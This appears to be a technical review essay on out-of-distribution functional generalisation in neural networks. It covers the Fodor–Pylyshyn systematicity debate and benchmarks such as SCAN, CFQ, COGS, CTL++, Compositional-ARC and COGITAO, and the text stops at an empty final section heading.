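# Out-of-distribution functional generalisation: do neural networks combine learned primitives into new functions?

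## What counts as generalising to a new function?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match those in a set of examples. A network generalises when it succeeds on cases outside that set, and the generalisation is out-of-distribution when the new cases differ systematically from the old ones. Usually the new cases are new inputs, as when a network that learned to recognise dogs from one set of photographs is tested on a different set. In out-of-distribution functional generalisation, the network succeeds on functions that were absent from training. A function, or task, is a mapping from inputs to outputs that someone asks a model to carry out, such as reversing a sequence.

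A network might generalise to a new function by recombining parts it learned in training, although training may leave it able to carry out only the functions it saw. These reusable parts are called primitives, and the rule that joins them into a function is a composition operator. The closure of a set of primitives is everything that the operator can build from them. Closures get large quickly. With twenty basic operations, there are 3.2 million ways to carry out five in a row, so a developer who wants a model to handle all of them cannot put them all in the training data.

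### Four tests on a string of digits

Suppose a network has been trained on two functions on four-digit strings. Reverse turns 4719 into 9174. Shift moves the first digit to the end, so 4719 becomes 7194. A researcher could then test whether the network generalises to a new function in at least four ways.

| Test | Training contained | The model must now | Correct answer for 4719 |
|---|---|---|---|
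| New input | reverse, on other strings | reverse | 9174 |
| Held-out composition | reverse and shift, but not this combination | reverse, then shift | 1749 |
| Deeper composition | reverse, shift and pairs of them | shift three times | 9471 |
| Untrained primitive | reverse, shift and combinations of them | replace each digit by the next one up | 5820 |

Only the last three are tests of functional generalisation, though the first is easily mistaken for the second. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) used lookup tables that pair each three-bit string with an arbitrary three-bit string. They trained 50,000 small recurrent networks (networks that read their input one symbol at a time) on eight tables and on all 64 ways of applying two tables in turn, withholding two of the eight possible inputs for each of the 64. On the withheld inputs the networks averaged 19.6%,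 and about 2% of them scored above 80%. An arbitrary table has no pattern to extrapolate, so the few that did well had probably learned to apply one table after the other. This is real evidence of composition, but training had included all 64 composed functions. In a separate experiment, they trained a network's input-output mappings on the single tables alone. It got 96% of all answers right, including those for composed functions, but only after they had specified the internal states it should pass through.

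*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) formalises the second test by defining a composition of length $k$ as $y = (f_k \circ \dots \circ f_1)(x)$, which applies $f_1$ first and $f_k$ last. The model trains on some of the possible sequences of $k$ functions and is tested only on the others. The strings $x$ come from the same uniform distribution both times, so only the function is new. Changing the order can change the function. Reverse then shift gives 1749, while shift then reverse gives 4917, so a model could train on one and be tested on the other.

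Systematicity is success on new combinations of known parts. Productivity, the third test, is success on combinations longer or deeper than any in training, but a longer sequence of primitives may not produce a new function. For example, shift, then reverse, then shift again turns 4719 into 9174, which is the same as reversing it once. On four-digit strings, these two primitives can make only eight different functions, however long the sequence, and six of those need at most two steps. If the tester names the steps, the model still has to carry out all three, but if the tester shows only inputs and outputs, the model is being tested on a function it has already trained on.

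No sequence of reverses and shifts can pass the fourth test. Both primitives only reorder digits, so any combination of them returns the same digits it was given, and 5820 contains digits that 4719 does not. A model that passes this test must be doing something other than recombining those two primitives.

Which of these tests a case belongs to depends on what counts as a primitive. The benchmark in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) includes a split that trains on left shifts by one to five places and tests on shifts by six to ten. If the primitive is a shift by one, then a shift by six repeats it six times, and the split tests depth. If each distance is a separate function, the split tests primitives that were missing from training. Another split does the reverse, training only on long shifts, such as seven, eight and nine places, so the model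 has to extract the reusable part. A third trains on over twenty primitives, each in isolation, and then tests on compositions. This is harder than holding out some compositions while training on others, because the model has never seen a composition.

Researchers in program synthesis, where the aim is to find a program that fits a specification, make similar distinctions. *ExeDec* (2023) groups five kinds of compositional test into three themes: longer programs, new mixtures of concepts, and new or altered operations. According to *Shedding Light in Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (2025), one test in the last group trains a model on an operation that runs along a list with "minimum", then tests it on the same operation with "maximum". I would need to know whether "maximum" occurred anywhere else in training before classifying this as a test of recombination or of new primitives.

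### How the model gets its instructions

A new function has no trained name, so the tester has to specify it another way, for example with a sequence of known names or an instruction in plain language. But a network that reads "reverse, then shift: 4719" as text computes a single function from text to text, and the whole string is an input to that function. The distinction between new inputs and new functions therefore depends on treating the instruction as separate from the data.

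Another way to specify a function is to give examples. These input-output pairs form the support set, and the new input the model has to answer is the query. Given 4719 → 1749 and 8305 → 0385, a model should answer the query 2640 with 4620. The support set has to be informative. The pair 1221 → 1221, for example, fits both reversing the string and leaving it unchanged. In-context learning means inferring the function from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. One way to produce it is meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from only a few examples.

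A hypernetwork instead outputs the weights of another network, the target network, which then processes the data. A short vector, the latent code, determines which function's weights it outputs. A new function requires a new code, so the question is whether codes absent from training produce working networks.

### What "composition" refers to

*What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) said that the field still had no mathematical definition of compositionality. The word is hard to define partly because it covers several operations.

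The digit example combines functions by applying them in sequence. The second function works on the first one's output, so an error in the first carries forward, and that output must be a valid input to the second. Liška and colleagues designed their tables so that every output of one is a valid input to any other.

Another way to combine modules is to add them in weight space. Each module is a matrix of weights $\Theta_k$, and a hypernetwork makes a new function by summing some of these matrices, in any order. The outputs of the separate modules do not determine the output of the combination, because the target network applies a nonlinear step after the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one module contributes 3 and another −2, their separate outputs are 3 and 0, and their combined output is 1. If the second module contributes −1 instead, the separate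 outputs are still 3 and 0, but the combined output is 2. A model that had memorised only each module's separate output for this input could not work out the combined output.

Another kind of generalisation combines independent factors, such as colour and shape. A model that has seen red circles and blue squares has to produce a red square. *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* (2024) focuses on this two-concept case and includes the example of a robot that must combine a walking task with an operational one. In the simplest version, neither factor affects the other and no intermediate result has to be passed on, so a network could handle the two in separate channels. That network might have no way to feed the output of one function into another.

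Linguists and philosophers have yet another sense in mind, in which the meaning of a whole expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. *Compositional Program Generation for Few-Shot Systematic Generalization* (2023) writes this as

$$\mu(\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)) = r(\alpha)(\mu(u_1),\dots,\mu(u_n)),$$

where $\alpha$ joins the parts $u_i$ into a larger expression, $\mu$ gives meanings, and $r(\alpha)$ combines the meanings of the parts. This is a condition on interpreting instructions. A model might interpret "reverse, then shift" correctly and still fail to carry it out, or carry out compositions well once some other system has parsed the instruction. Success with colours and shapes is thus weak evidence about sequences of functions, and success with summed weights is weak evidence about either.

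### A definition in symbols

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, offer a definition broad enough to take in several of these operators. A compositional task family has $M$ modules, and each task uses at most $K$ of them. A list $z$ of $M$ numbers between 0 and 1 records the choice, with zeros for the modules left out:

$$1 \le \lVert z \rVert_0 \le K \le M,$$

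where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. The composition operator $C$ turns each permitted $z$ into a function, $C(z) = f_z$, and it has to meet two conditions. It must be injective, so that different choices of $z$ always give different functions. And the length of the shortest program that implements $C$ must grow more slowly than exponentially as $K$ grows. The first condition makes every component count for something. The second excludes a family in which each combination behaves in its own arbitrary way, because the shortest description of such a family would be close to a list of all its members, and that list grows very fast. Choosing 2 modules out of 20 gives 190 combinations, choosing 5 gives 15,504, and choosing 10 gives 184,756.

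Compositional generalisation is then a relation between the training tasks and the whole family. Write $L(\theta, z)$ for the average error of a model with weights $\theta$ on task $z$. The model generalises compositionally if there is a training distribution $p_{\text{train}}$, covering a number of tasks that grows sub-exponentially in $K$, for which

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{train}}}[L(\theta,z)] \;\Rightarrow\; \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p}[L(\theta,z)].$$

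The condition is that any weights that do as well as possible on the training tasks also do as well as possible on the full distribution of tasks, $p$. Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks came close to this on held-out tasks, given enough scale and suitable training tasks.

The definition is stricter than a benchmark might be, because it requires success across the family rather than a good average on a few held-out cases. But it is lenient about training, since it requires only that some suitable training distribution exists and concerns the best possible weights, which an actual training run may not find.

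The digit example fits the definition with some adjustment. A list $z$ that marks "reverse" and "shift" as present does not record which comes first, so the example needs separate modules for "reverse in first place", "reverse in second place" and so on. Even then, injectivity fails at three steps, since shift–reverse–shift and reverse–reverse–reverse are the same function. The fourth test falls outside the definition because the $M$ modules are fixed from the start. Redhardt and colleagues point out that a model has no opportunity to learn a module that never appears in training.

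### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The terms systematicity and productivity come from a dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s many psychologists began using neural networks as models of thought, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that connectionism could succeed only as an account of how the brain implements thought.

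Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise is that thought is systematic. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book could easily understand one without the other, because each page can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn also believed that thought is productive, meaning that there is no limit in principle on how many thoughts a person can have. They knew that connectionists would reject this because people lose track of sentences nested a few clauses deep, so they based their argument on systematicity, the weaker premise.

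The second premise is that classical symbol systems explain systematicity. In a classical system, a complex representation literally contains its parts, and the operations on it depend on its structure. For example, a machine might write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape, whatever P and Q are. The representations of the two sentences about John consist of the same three parts in different positions, so a system that can build one can build the other.

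The third premise is that networks lack such an explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn pictured a network in which one node stands for "A and B" and another for A, with a connection between them. The first node does not contain the second, and a network with a node for "John loves the girl" need not have one for "the girl loves John". A designer could choose to build only networks that have both, but then the systematicity would come from that choice. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that produces systematic minds and rules out unsystematic ones, and the only one they knew of was classical architecture. Connectionists therefore face a dilemma, because networks without structured representations leave systematicity unexplained and networks that have them merely implement a classical machine.

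This argument is about explanation, so a good score on held-out compositions does not refute it by itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically. They also restricted systematicity to syntax. They observed that vocabulary really is like a phrase book, since a person can know the word "cat" without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to. Learning a word corresponds to acquiring a new primitive, and their argument gives no reason to expect a classical system to do that automatically.

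### Smolensky's reply

The third premise is the vulnerable one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that spreading a representation over many units is not the same as giving it meaningful parts. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how a representation can be spread out and still have meaningful parts. He split a structure into roles, such as "first digit", and fillers, such as 4, and gave each a vector. He bound each filler to its role by multiplying every element of one vector by every element of the other (the tensor product), then added the products for all the pairs to represent the whole structure.

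A two-digit string can illustrate this. Let the filler for each digit be the digit itself, let the role "first" be the vector (1, 1), and let "second" be (1, −1). Then 47 becomes 4 × (1, 1) + 7 × (1, −1) = (11, −3). Both digits can be recovered, since half the sum of the two numbers is 4 and half their difference is 7. Flipping the sign of the second number gives (11, 3), which is the code for 74. The same flip reverses any two-digit string, so the operation works on the string's structure even though no unit holds either digit.

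Researchers disagree about whether this escapes the dilemma. Smolensky denied that he was merely implementing a symbol system. He wanted networks to satisfy many soft constraints in parallel, and he thought that networks built only to run symbolic rules would be as brittle as the rules. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that parts which are not physically present in a representation cannot cause anything. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), replied that nobody had shown such causation to be impossible. He also argued that if such networks do process structure properly, they are classical systems of a new and interesting kind. The sign flip above supports Smolensky on the narrower point, since it is sensitive to structure without any explicit parts. On whether to call such networks classical, Aydede seems right that Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition does not specify how a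 machine must store its symbols.

However, Smolensky chose his vectors by hand, and the demand for a mechanism was to explain why a network would end up with such vectors. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, present evidence that ordinary training can produce them. They trained ten networks to reverse lists of letters, with no tensor products built in, and all ten scored 100% on unseen lists. They then fitted tensor product vectors to the encodings inside trained networks, including seven large language models, and replaced the original encodings with the fitted vectors. The networks' behaviour changed little. In the reversal networks, the vectors represent the structure of the list, with letters as fillers and positions as roles, and the 100% is a score on new inputs to a trained function. Because the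 reversal experiment used only one function, it cannot show whether "reverse" is itself a part that such a network could combine with "shift".

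## What have the compositional benchmarks shown?

Several benchmarks released between 2017 and 2022 test whether networks can recombine trained primitives, and ordinary networks failed most of them at the time of release. Some later networks score above 99% on the same tests, but their developers had often changed the training data as well as the network. A higher score may mean that the network learned to compose, or only that its training covered more of the combinations.

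### Lookup tables and SCAN

In the lookup-table test of Liška and colleagues, one table might turn 001 into 110 and another might turn 110 into 111. A network that has to apply the first table and then the second to 001 should write both results in a row, 110111. Because every table is one-to-one, a network could rule out the six outputs it had seen for that pair of tables and guess between the other two. This would get about half of the answers right at best, so it cannot explain the few networks that scored above 80%. When Liška and colleagues trained networks on pairs whose names had no consistent relation to the underlying tables, the average score fell from 19.6% to 4.6%, so even the typical network was making some use of the names.

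*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) used a miniature language instead of arbitrary tables. Its dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands with sequences of actions. For example, "jump around right" means repeating a right turn and a jump four times, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means two left turns, a jump and three walks. The language has 13 words and six actions, and every command has exactly one correct action sequence.

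They tried 180 recurrent network designs, first on a random split with 80% of the commands in training. The best design got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. One network got 54% right after training on only 2% of the commands, and about 93% after training on 4%. But many commands consist of two shorter ones joined by "and" or "after", and even in the 2% experiment, all the shorter commands in the test had already appeared in training, about eight times each on average. So the network mostly had to join familiar halves, which is a shallow kind of composition.

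The length split tests productivity. Networks were trained on every command that needs up to 22 actions and tested on the 3,920 commands that need between 24 and 48. The best network scored 20.8%. To check whether the networks were producing the right actions but stopping too early, Lake and Baroni supplied the correct output length. The best score rose to 60.2%, so early stopping was much, but not all, of the problem. Even with the length supplied, accuracy fell from 96% on commands with 24 actions to 23% on commands with 48.

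The "add jump" split tests systematicity. In training, the network sees "jump" only on its own, but it sees all the simple and compound commands for the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run around left". It is then tested on compound commands with "jump". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports that standard recurrent networks did badly on this split. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, later scored 0.73%.

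It is debatable how much this failure proves. A person told that "dax" is a verb can immediately use it in "dax twice", but the network has only one example of "jump" and little evidence that "jump" takes the same modifiers as "walk". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. João Loula, Baroni and Lake responded to such worries with splits in which every word is familiar. For example, a network might train on many commands containing "jump", "around" and "right" but never see "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks behaved considerably more systematically on these splits, though Loula and his co-authors still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

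### CFQ and COGS

A random split is too easy a test, and a split by length changes more than the combinations of primitives. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to change only the combinations. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, such as "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?" The network has to translate each question into a database query that would find the answer.

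Keysers and colleagues call the rules that generate a question its atoms, and the ways those rules fit together its compounds. If training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a test could use "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" The atoms are the same and the compounds are new. To measure how far a real split achieves this, they compare how often each item $k$ occurs in training ($p_k$) and in the test ($q_k$):

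$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

$D$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For atoms, $\alpha$ is 0.5, which treats training and test alike. For compounds it is 0.1, which makes $D$ depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose there are only two compounds, one making up 90% of training and the other 90% of the test. The divergence is 0.40 with $\alpha = 0.5$ but only 0.15 with $\alpha = 0.1$, because training contains at least some examples of both. A high compound divergence is therefore hard to reach without removing many of the test's compounds from training. Keysers and colleagues searched for splits with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the largest compound divergence they could get, about 0.7. A random split of CFQ has a divergence of zero for both atoms and compounds.

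All three kinds of network tested failed to generalise compositionally, and their accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. If the networks had learned the rules as separate parts, their accuracy should not have depended on which combinations they were trained on. Much of their success on easier splits therefore probably came from overlap between the combinations in the training and test sets.

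Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen built COGS in 2020 to study similar questions about English grammar. The network reads a sentence such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma" and writes a logical form that records what kind of thing each object is and who did what to it. Eighteen of the 21 kinds of test in COGS are lexical, and most of these involve a noun or verb that occurs once in training and then appears in new contexts. The other three use known words in new and more complex sentence structures. Later methods that nearly solved the lexical tests made no progress on the structural ones.

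### CTL++

*CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) is a stricter version of the lookup-table test. Researchers had mostly used the original tables to test networks on longer chains of functions than those in training. Csordás and colleagues instead sorted the functions into groups and controlled which groups could follow each other. Given an item such as "d a b 3", the network must apply b to the symbol 3, then a to the result, then d.

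In one version, neighbouring functions always come from different groups in training and from the same group in testing. A second version does the reverse. Both include every single function in training, and all the networks scored about 100% on new examples of the trained patterns. Their average accuracies on the untrained patterns were as follows.

| Network | Trained across groups, tested within them | Trained within groups, tested across them |
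|---|---|---|
| Two-directional recurrent network | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer | 21% | 75% |
| Neural data router | 34% | 75% |

The neural data router, a transformer modified for step-by-step computation, handles longer chains of the original tables perfectly. Its poor results here are good evidence that productivity and systematicity are separate abilities, at least in networks. Training was also unreliable, which the average scores don't show. Of 25 neural data routers that differed only in their random starting point, 8 scored above 95% on the easier version and none did on the harder one.

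Csordás and colleagues traced the failure of one network to how it represented symbols. It used one vector for the symbol 6 when a function from the first group produced it and a different vector when a function from the second group did. Functions in each group had only ever received their own group's version, so even a well-trained function could not use the correct output of a function from the other group. In the successful networks, all the functions shared a single representation of each symbol.

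A third version measures how much overlap between groups a network needs. It has 32 functions and eight symbols, and some of the functions receive results from both groups during training. The neural data router reached 100% only when 16 of the 32 functions did so and each had received at least six of the eight symbols from both groups. That is a lot of overlap for such a small domain, and natural language text could not contain that much for every pair of words.

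### Better training, better networks and more data

Researchers have raised the scores in several ways, and the evidence for composition depends on what they changed. Csordás and colleagues report that ordinary networks can nearly solve COGS if the training procedure is carefully tuned. Tuning does not change the training sentences, so wider coverage cannot explain the improvement. Some of the early failures were evidently due to poor training rather than limits on what the networks could learn. But CFQ remained much harder even with the same tuning. A 2022 analysis by Ben Bogin and others suggests that this is because the difficult questions in CFQ contain small local structures missing from training.

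Changing the network's design also leaves the training data unchanged. The 2019 work on separating syntax and semantics substantially improved a recurrent network's results on SCAN by processing word order and word meanings in separate streams. The network does compose, but its designer supplied part of that ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have said that it succeeds because someone built a classical distinction into it.

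Results are hardest to interpret for models pretrained on large amounts of text. Outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, and if they don't know which combinations are new, they can't tell whether a high score comes from composing primitives or from having trained on the same combinations. SCAN has been public since 2017 and "jump twice" is ordinary English, so a language model that carries out the command may have been trained on that combination. For this reason, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) trained their main models in *COGITAO* from scratch.

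### Meta-learning for compositionality

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to train the skill of composing directly by giving a network a different miniature language in each training episode.

1. A program generates a random grammar. Four invented words stand for colours, and three more are functions that repeat or rearrange whatever stands next to them.
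2. The program uses this grammar to produce 14 study examples, which are the support set, and 10 queries. Each study example pairs a phrase with a row of coloured circles.
3. The network reads one query together with all the study examples and produces a row of circles. Training then adjusts its weights towards the right answer. The network also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples.
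4. The next episode uses another grammar, so it does not help to remember what a word meant last time. There are 100,000 training episodes.
5. In the test, the weights stay fixed and the network faces a new grammar.

In one such language, "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue. "Blicket" between two colours puts the first on both sides of the second, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

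Lake and Baroni gave this language to 25 people, who learned the words from 14 examples and then answered 10 queries. They gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% when the correct answer was longer than any in the examples. The network, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights, scored 82.4% and 77.8% when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers. When they always took its most likely answer instead, the network from the best training run got everything right.

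The network's mistakes also resembled people's. Both sometimes gave each word exactly one circle, treating function words as if they named colours. This mistake accounted for 24% of people's errors and 56% of the network's. However, Lake and Baroni had added imitations of typical human errors to the training answers, about as often as people make them. The resemblance shows that a network can learn human biases along with a rule, but it is weak evidence that people and the network arrive at their answers in the same way.

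The method also greatly improved results on the older benchmarks, where Lake and Baroni shuffled word meanings between episodes instead of inventing new grammars. The table gives exact-match accuracy for the same transformer design under both kinds of training.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "add jump" | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87% | 99.96% |
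| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00% | 99.94% |
| COGS, 18 lexical tests | 93.92% | 99.13% |

Shuffling the meanings widens the coverage of the training data. The network practises compound commands under many assignments of actions to words, so it cannot rely on one fixed action for each word. But the test commands are still missing from training, so the network has to work out what "jump" currently means and apply the modifiers to that. This is composition in the sense of systematicity. The shuffling did not improve productivity, since the meta-learned network got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural tests in COGS.

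### Did the training episodes supply the skill?

Critics object that the network practised what the test was meant to reveal. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) compared the 100,000 training grammars with the 200 validation grammars, which Lake and Baroni had held back to check the network's progress. If the choice of words and colours is ignored, 179 of the 200 had the same function rules as a training grammar. A network could do well on those by recognising the rules and working out what each word stood for.

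This is a serious point about the validation grammars, but it does not apply to the comparison with people. Lake and Baroni excluded the grammar used in that comparison from training, including any version with its words and colours relabelled. Its set of three rules was therefore new, although the individual rules may have appeared in training.

Woydt and colleagues also found the network inconsistent. On its worst validation grammar, it answered only 41% of queries correctly, often treating a word that meant "twice" as "thrice". They seem to have tested the version that Lake and Baroni trained on human-like errors, so some of this inconsistency may be by design.

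That defence does not work against Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They tested the version trained only on correct answers, which had the best record for systematic behaviour. They kept the grammar and study examples from the human experiment, generated 100 new queries and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the queries, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25.

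The network could handle a query of the form "x surround y after z thrice" when x, y and z were all the same colour, but often failed when x was a different colour from y and z. Its accuracy on these harder queries depended on which colour it had seen only in isolation. It was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Changing the order of the study examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%. A system that applied the rule to whatever colour filled the slot would not show these differences. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that minds do not have this kind of unevenness.

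Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested functions with output lengths absent from training. In the original training, functions had always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating a colour three or five times, but not nine. Nine circles might be too long an answer for it, but length can't explain why it also failed to learn a word that leaves a single colour as it is, which produces only one circle. When they trained new networks without any functions that produce four circles, those networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though their training had included functions that produce three and five.

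Lake and Baroni had reported that the network could infer some rules absent from meta-learning, and the two results are compatible if those rules stayed close to the trained kind. They also acknowledged that the method does not help with a new kind of episode. They said it works when a new episode resembles the training episodes as a whole, even if the query is unlike any of the study examples.

The objection is partly right, because the experiments do not show that a network becomes systematic without practice at composing, and they do not provide the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. They do show that a standard transformer can learn a procedure for combining words whose meanings it has only just been given, and can apply it to many combinations that were not in training. This goes beyond memorising functions, though the procedure works inconsistently and covers a narrow family of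 rules.

It is harder to say how people differ. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the human participants needed no meta-learning. But those participants were adults who had used language for decades, and Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become systematic through practice. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the 100 new queries. That seems likely for a rule such as "repeat four times", but nobody gave those queries to people.

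### How well people compose functions

*Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines* (Zhou, Lake and Williams, 2024) offers a closer comparison because its task keeps the primitives separate until the test. In an online game, 117 people saw nine examples of how each of three different factory units changed cartoon cars. They then had to build the car that would come out of two units in a row, with no examples of any pair and no feedback.

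The pairs were chosen so that order would matter. Suppose one unit adds a window to a car without one, and another paints windows green. If the car goes through the first unit and then the second, it ends up with a green window. In the opposite order, there is no window to paint yet, so the new window stays plain. If a third unit removes the window first, the painting unit has no effect. Someone who just added the two changes together would get several of these cases wrong.

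People were right 95.4% of the time on single units and 86.8% on pairs. If errors on each unit were independent, the expected score on pairs would be about 91% (0.954 × 0.954). Composing the units therefore seems to have caused only a few additional errors. The most common mistakes were applying only one of the two units and applying them in the wrong order. Accuracy was about the same whichever way the units interacted. However, Zhou and colleagues invited only people who had scored over 90% on questions about the rules of the game.

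Zhou and colleagues used meta-learning to train a transformer on the same kind of task. They withheld from training all the functions that people had seen, which makes the test stricter than one that only recombines familiar functions. On the trials reserved for the comparison, the network scored 81.9% and people scored 85.7%. Further training on human answers and on artificial examples with human-like errors raised the network's score to 88.6%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the network and people appear to have been about equally accurate.

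They had not had the same preparation. The network went through 50,000 training episodes, each of which included queries about both orders of a pair of functions. The experiment is therefore open to the same objection as the one with invented words, because the network had practised composing, though never with these functions. The withheld functions were also of the same kind as the training functions, since each was an edit to one part of a car.

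### Grid puzzles

Puzzles with coloured grids can test composition without words. Most derive from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. An ARC task shows a few pairs of grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this format to separate learning rules from composing them. The grids are 10 by 10 cells. In a given episode, L-shaped objects might move down by one cell, green objects might flip over, and any object that shares its grid with a certain grey shape might grow upwards. The study examples show each change alone and each pair together. The query contains an object to which all three apply. As in meta-learning for compositionality, the rules change from episode to episode.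 The combinations of three changes in the test never occur in training, although the network has practised other combinations of three.

For comparison, Mondorf and colleagues ran an easier version in which the study examples show the full triple. They tested their own small network, three general language models and the model that won the 2024 ARC Prize, a public competition on ARC puzzles.

| Model | Examples show the triple | Model must compose the triple |
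|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 2024 ARC Prize winner | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, with extra training on the study examples | not tested | 78.2% |
| Small network with meta-learning | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The small network has 5.7 million weights and the prize winner has 8 billion. Across four splits of the data, the small network averaged 86.7% on problems that required composition. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the pairs from the study examples and left only the single changes, its average fell to 21.0%. When they removed the single changes and kept the pairs, it fell only to 75.3%. The network was mostly extending pairs by one more step, and had much more trouble building a triple from single changes.

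The language models' low scores are less informative than they look. The small network was trained on tens of thousands of episodes in which several cues in one grid meant several changes at once. The language models had to guess that convention from 12 examples, and in more than 30% of its errors o3-mini applied just one of the changes. These errors could reflect a failure to compose or a different reading of the puzzle. The prize winner's improvement gives some support to the second explanation, since a little extra training on the study examples, which contained no triples, raised its score from 0.7% to 78.2%. The three general models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

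COGITAO gives the network the name of each transformation instead of examples, so the network doesn't have to infer the rule. It has 28 transformations, such as moving, rotating or mirroring an object, and a sequence of names specifies which to apply and in what order. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four kinds of network with about a million weights each, using 100,000 examples per experiment. They repeated each experiment with five different sets of sequences.

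When training contained single transformations and some pairs, the networks got between 17% and 81% of new grids right for the trained sequences. On untrained pairs of the same transformations, none scored above 0.1%. Surprisingly, they did slightly better on sequences of three, scoring between 4.0% and 8.3%, possibly because some longer sequences reduce to shorter ones. For example, mirroring an object twice restores it. In many of the failures, the network carried out a transformation from training instead of the one named.

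Larger networks, longer training and more examples did not help much. The weakest network's failure on new sequences is unsurprising, since it had not mastered the trained ones either, but the strongest had learned those fairly well. The contrast with Compositional-ARC is striking because both experiments use similar grids and small transformers. The most obvious difference is that the Compositional-ARC network was given new rules in every episode, while the others learned one fixed set of names. The experiments also differ in format and transformations, so they don't show whether this caused the difference in results.

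In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) used re-arc, a set of programs by Michael Hodel that produce unlimited new examples of the 400 original ARC training tasks. They trained a separate version of a transformer with 1.7 million weights on each of 302 tasks. On 210 of these, it got more than 80% of individual cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids. They call this a compositional gap and conclude that the transformer had learned local patterns but could not combine them into a complete answer.

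Each version of the model was tested on new grids for the one task it had trained on. This tests generalisation to new inputs, so the gap is not evidence about held-out compositions. Per-cell and whole-grid accuracy would also differ if the model had no problem with composition. A model that gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 37% of ten-by-ten grids. At 90% per cell, it would complete almost none. Where a task changes only a few cells, a model can also get a high per-cell score by copying the input.

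Ingram and Merritt also argue that the limit lies in the transformer's design and not in its size or data. Results from a model with 1.7 million weights are weak evidence for ruling out size. An independent study supports their argument better. It trained a separate, improved transformer on each of the 400 tasks, with up to a million examples per task, and the transformer trained to pack shapes into a space still solved none of its test grids. This suggests an obstacle to learning that function, but again it is weak evidence about whether a network can combine functions it has already learned.

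### What an ARC-AGI score measures

ARC is now called ARC-AGI, and developers of the most capable models often report their scores on its successive versions. A high score is good evidence that a system can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples and apply them exactly. It is much weaker evidence of composition, because ARC-AGI has no list of primitives and no record of which combinations a model has practised. A puzzle that is new to the public may still use a combination that was common in a model's training data.

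Failures on ARC are also hard to interpret because one puzzle can differ from the next in its objects, rule and number of steps all at once. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues first worked on ARC, but switched to generated puzzles because ARC had too few examples and too much variety for controlled experiments.

Finally, an ARC score measures the whole system, not just the trained network. The 2024 prize winner searches through many candidate answers and continues training on the examples in the test. Without that extra training, it failed almost completely on Compositional-ARC. Its success on ARC therefore did not show whether the network alone could compose three changes that it had seen in pairs. To use a newer model's score as evidence about composition, a researcher would need to know what the model had been trained on, then test it on puzzles that combine the same primitives in new ways.

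## Can a model infer a new kind of function from examples alone?

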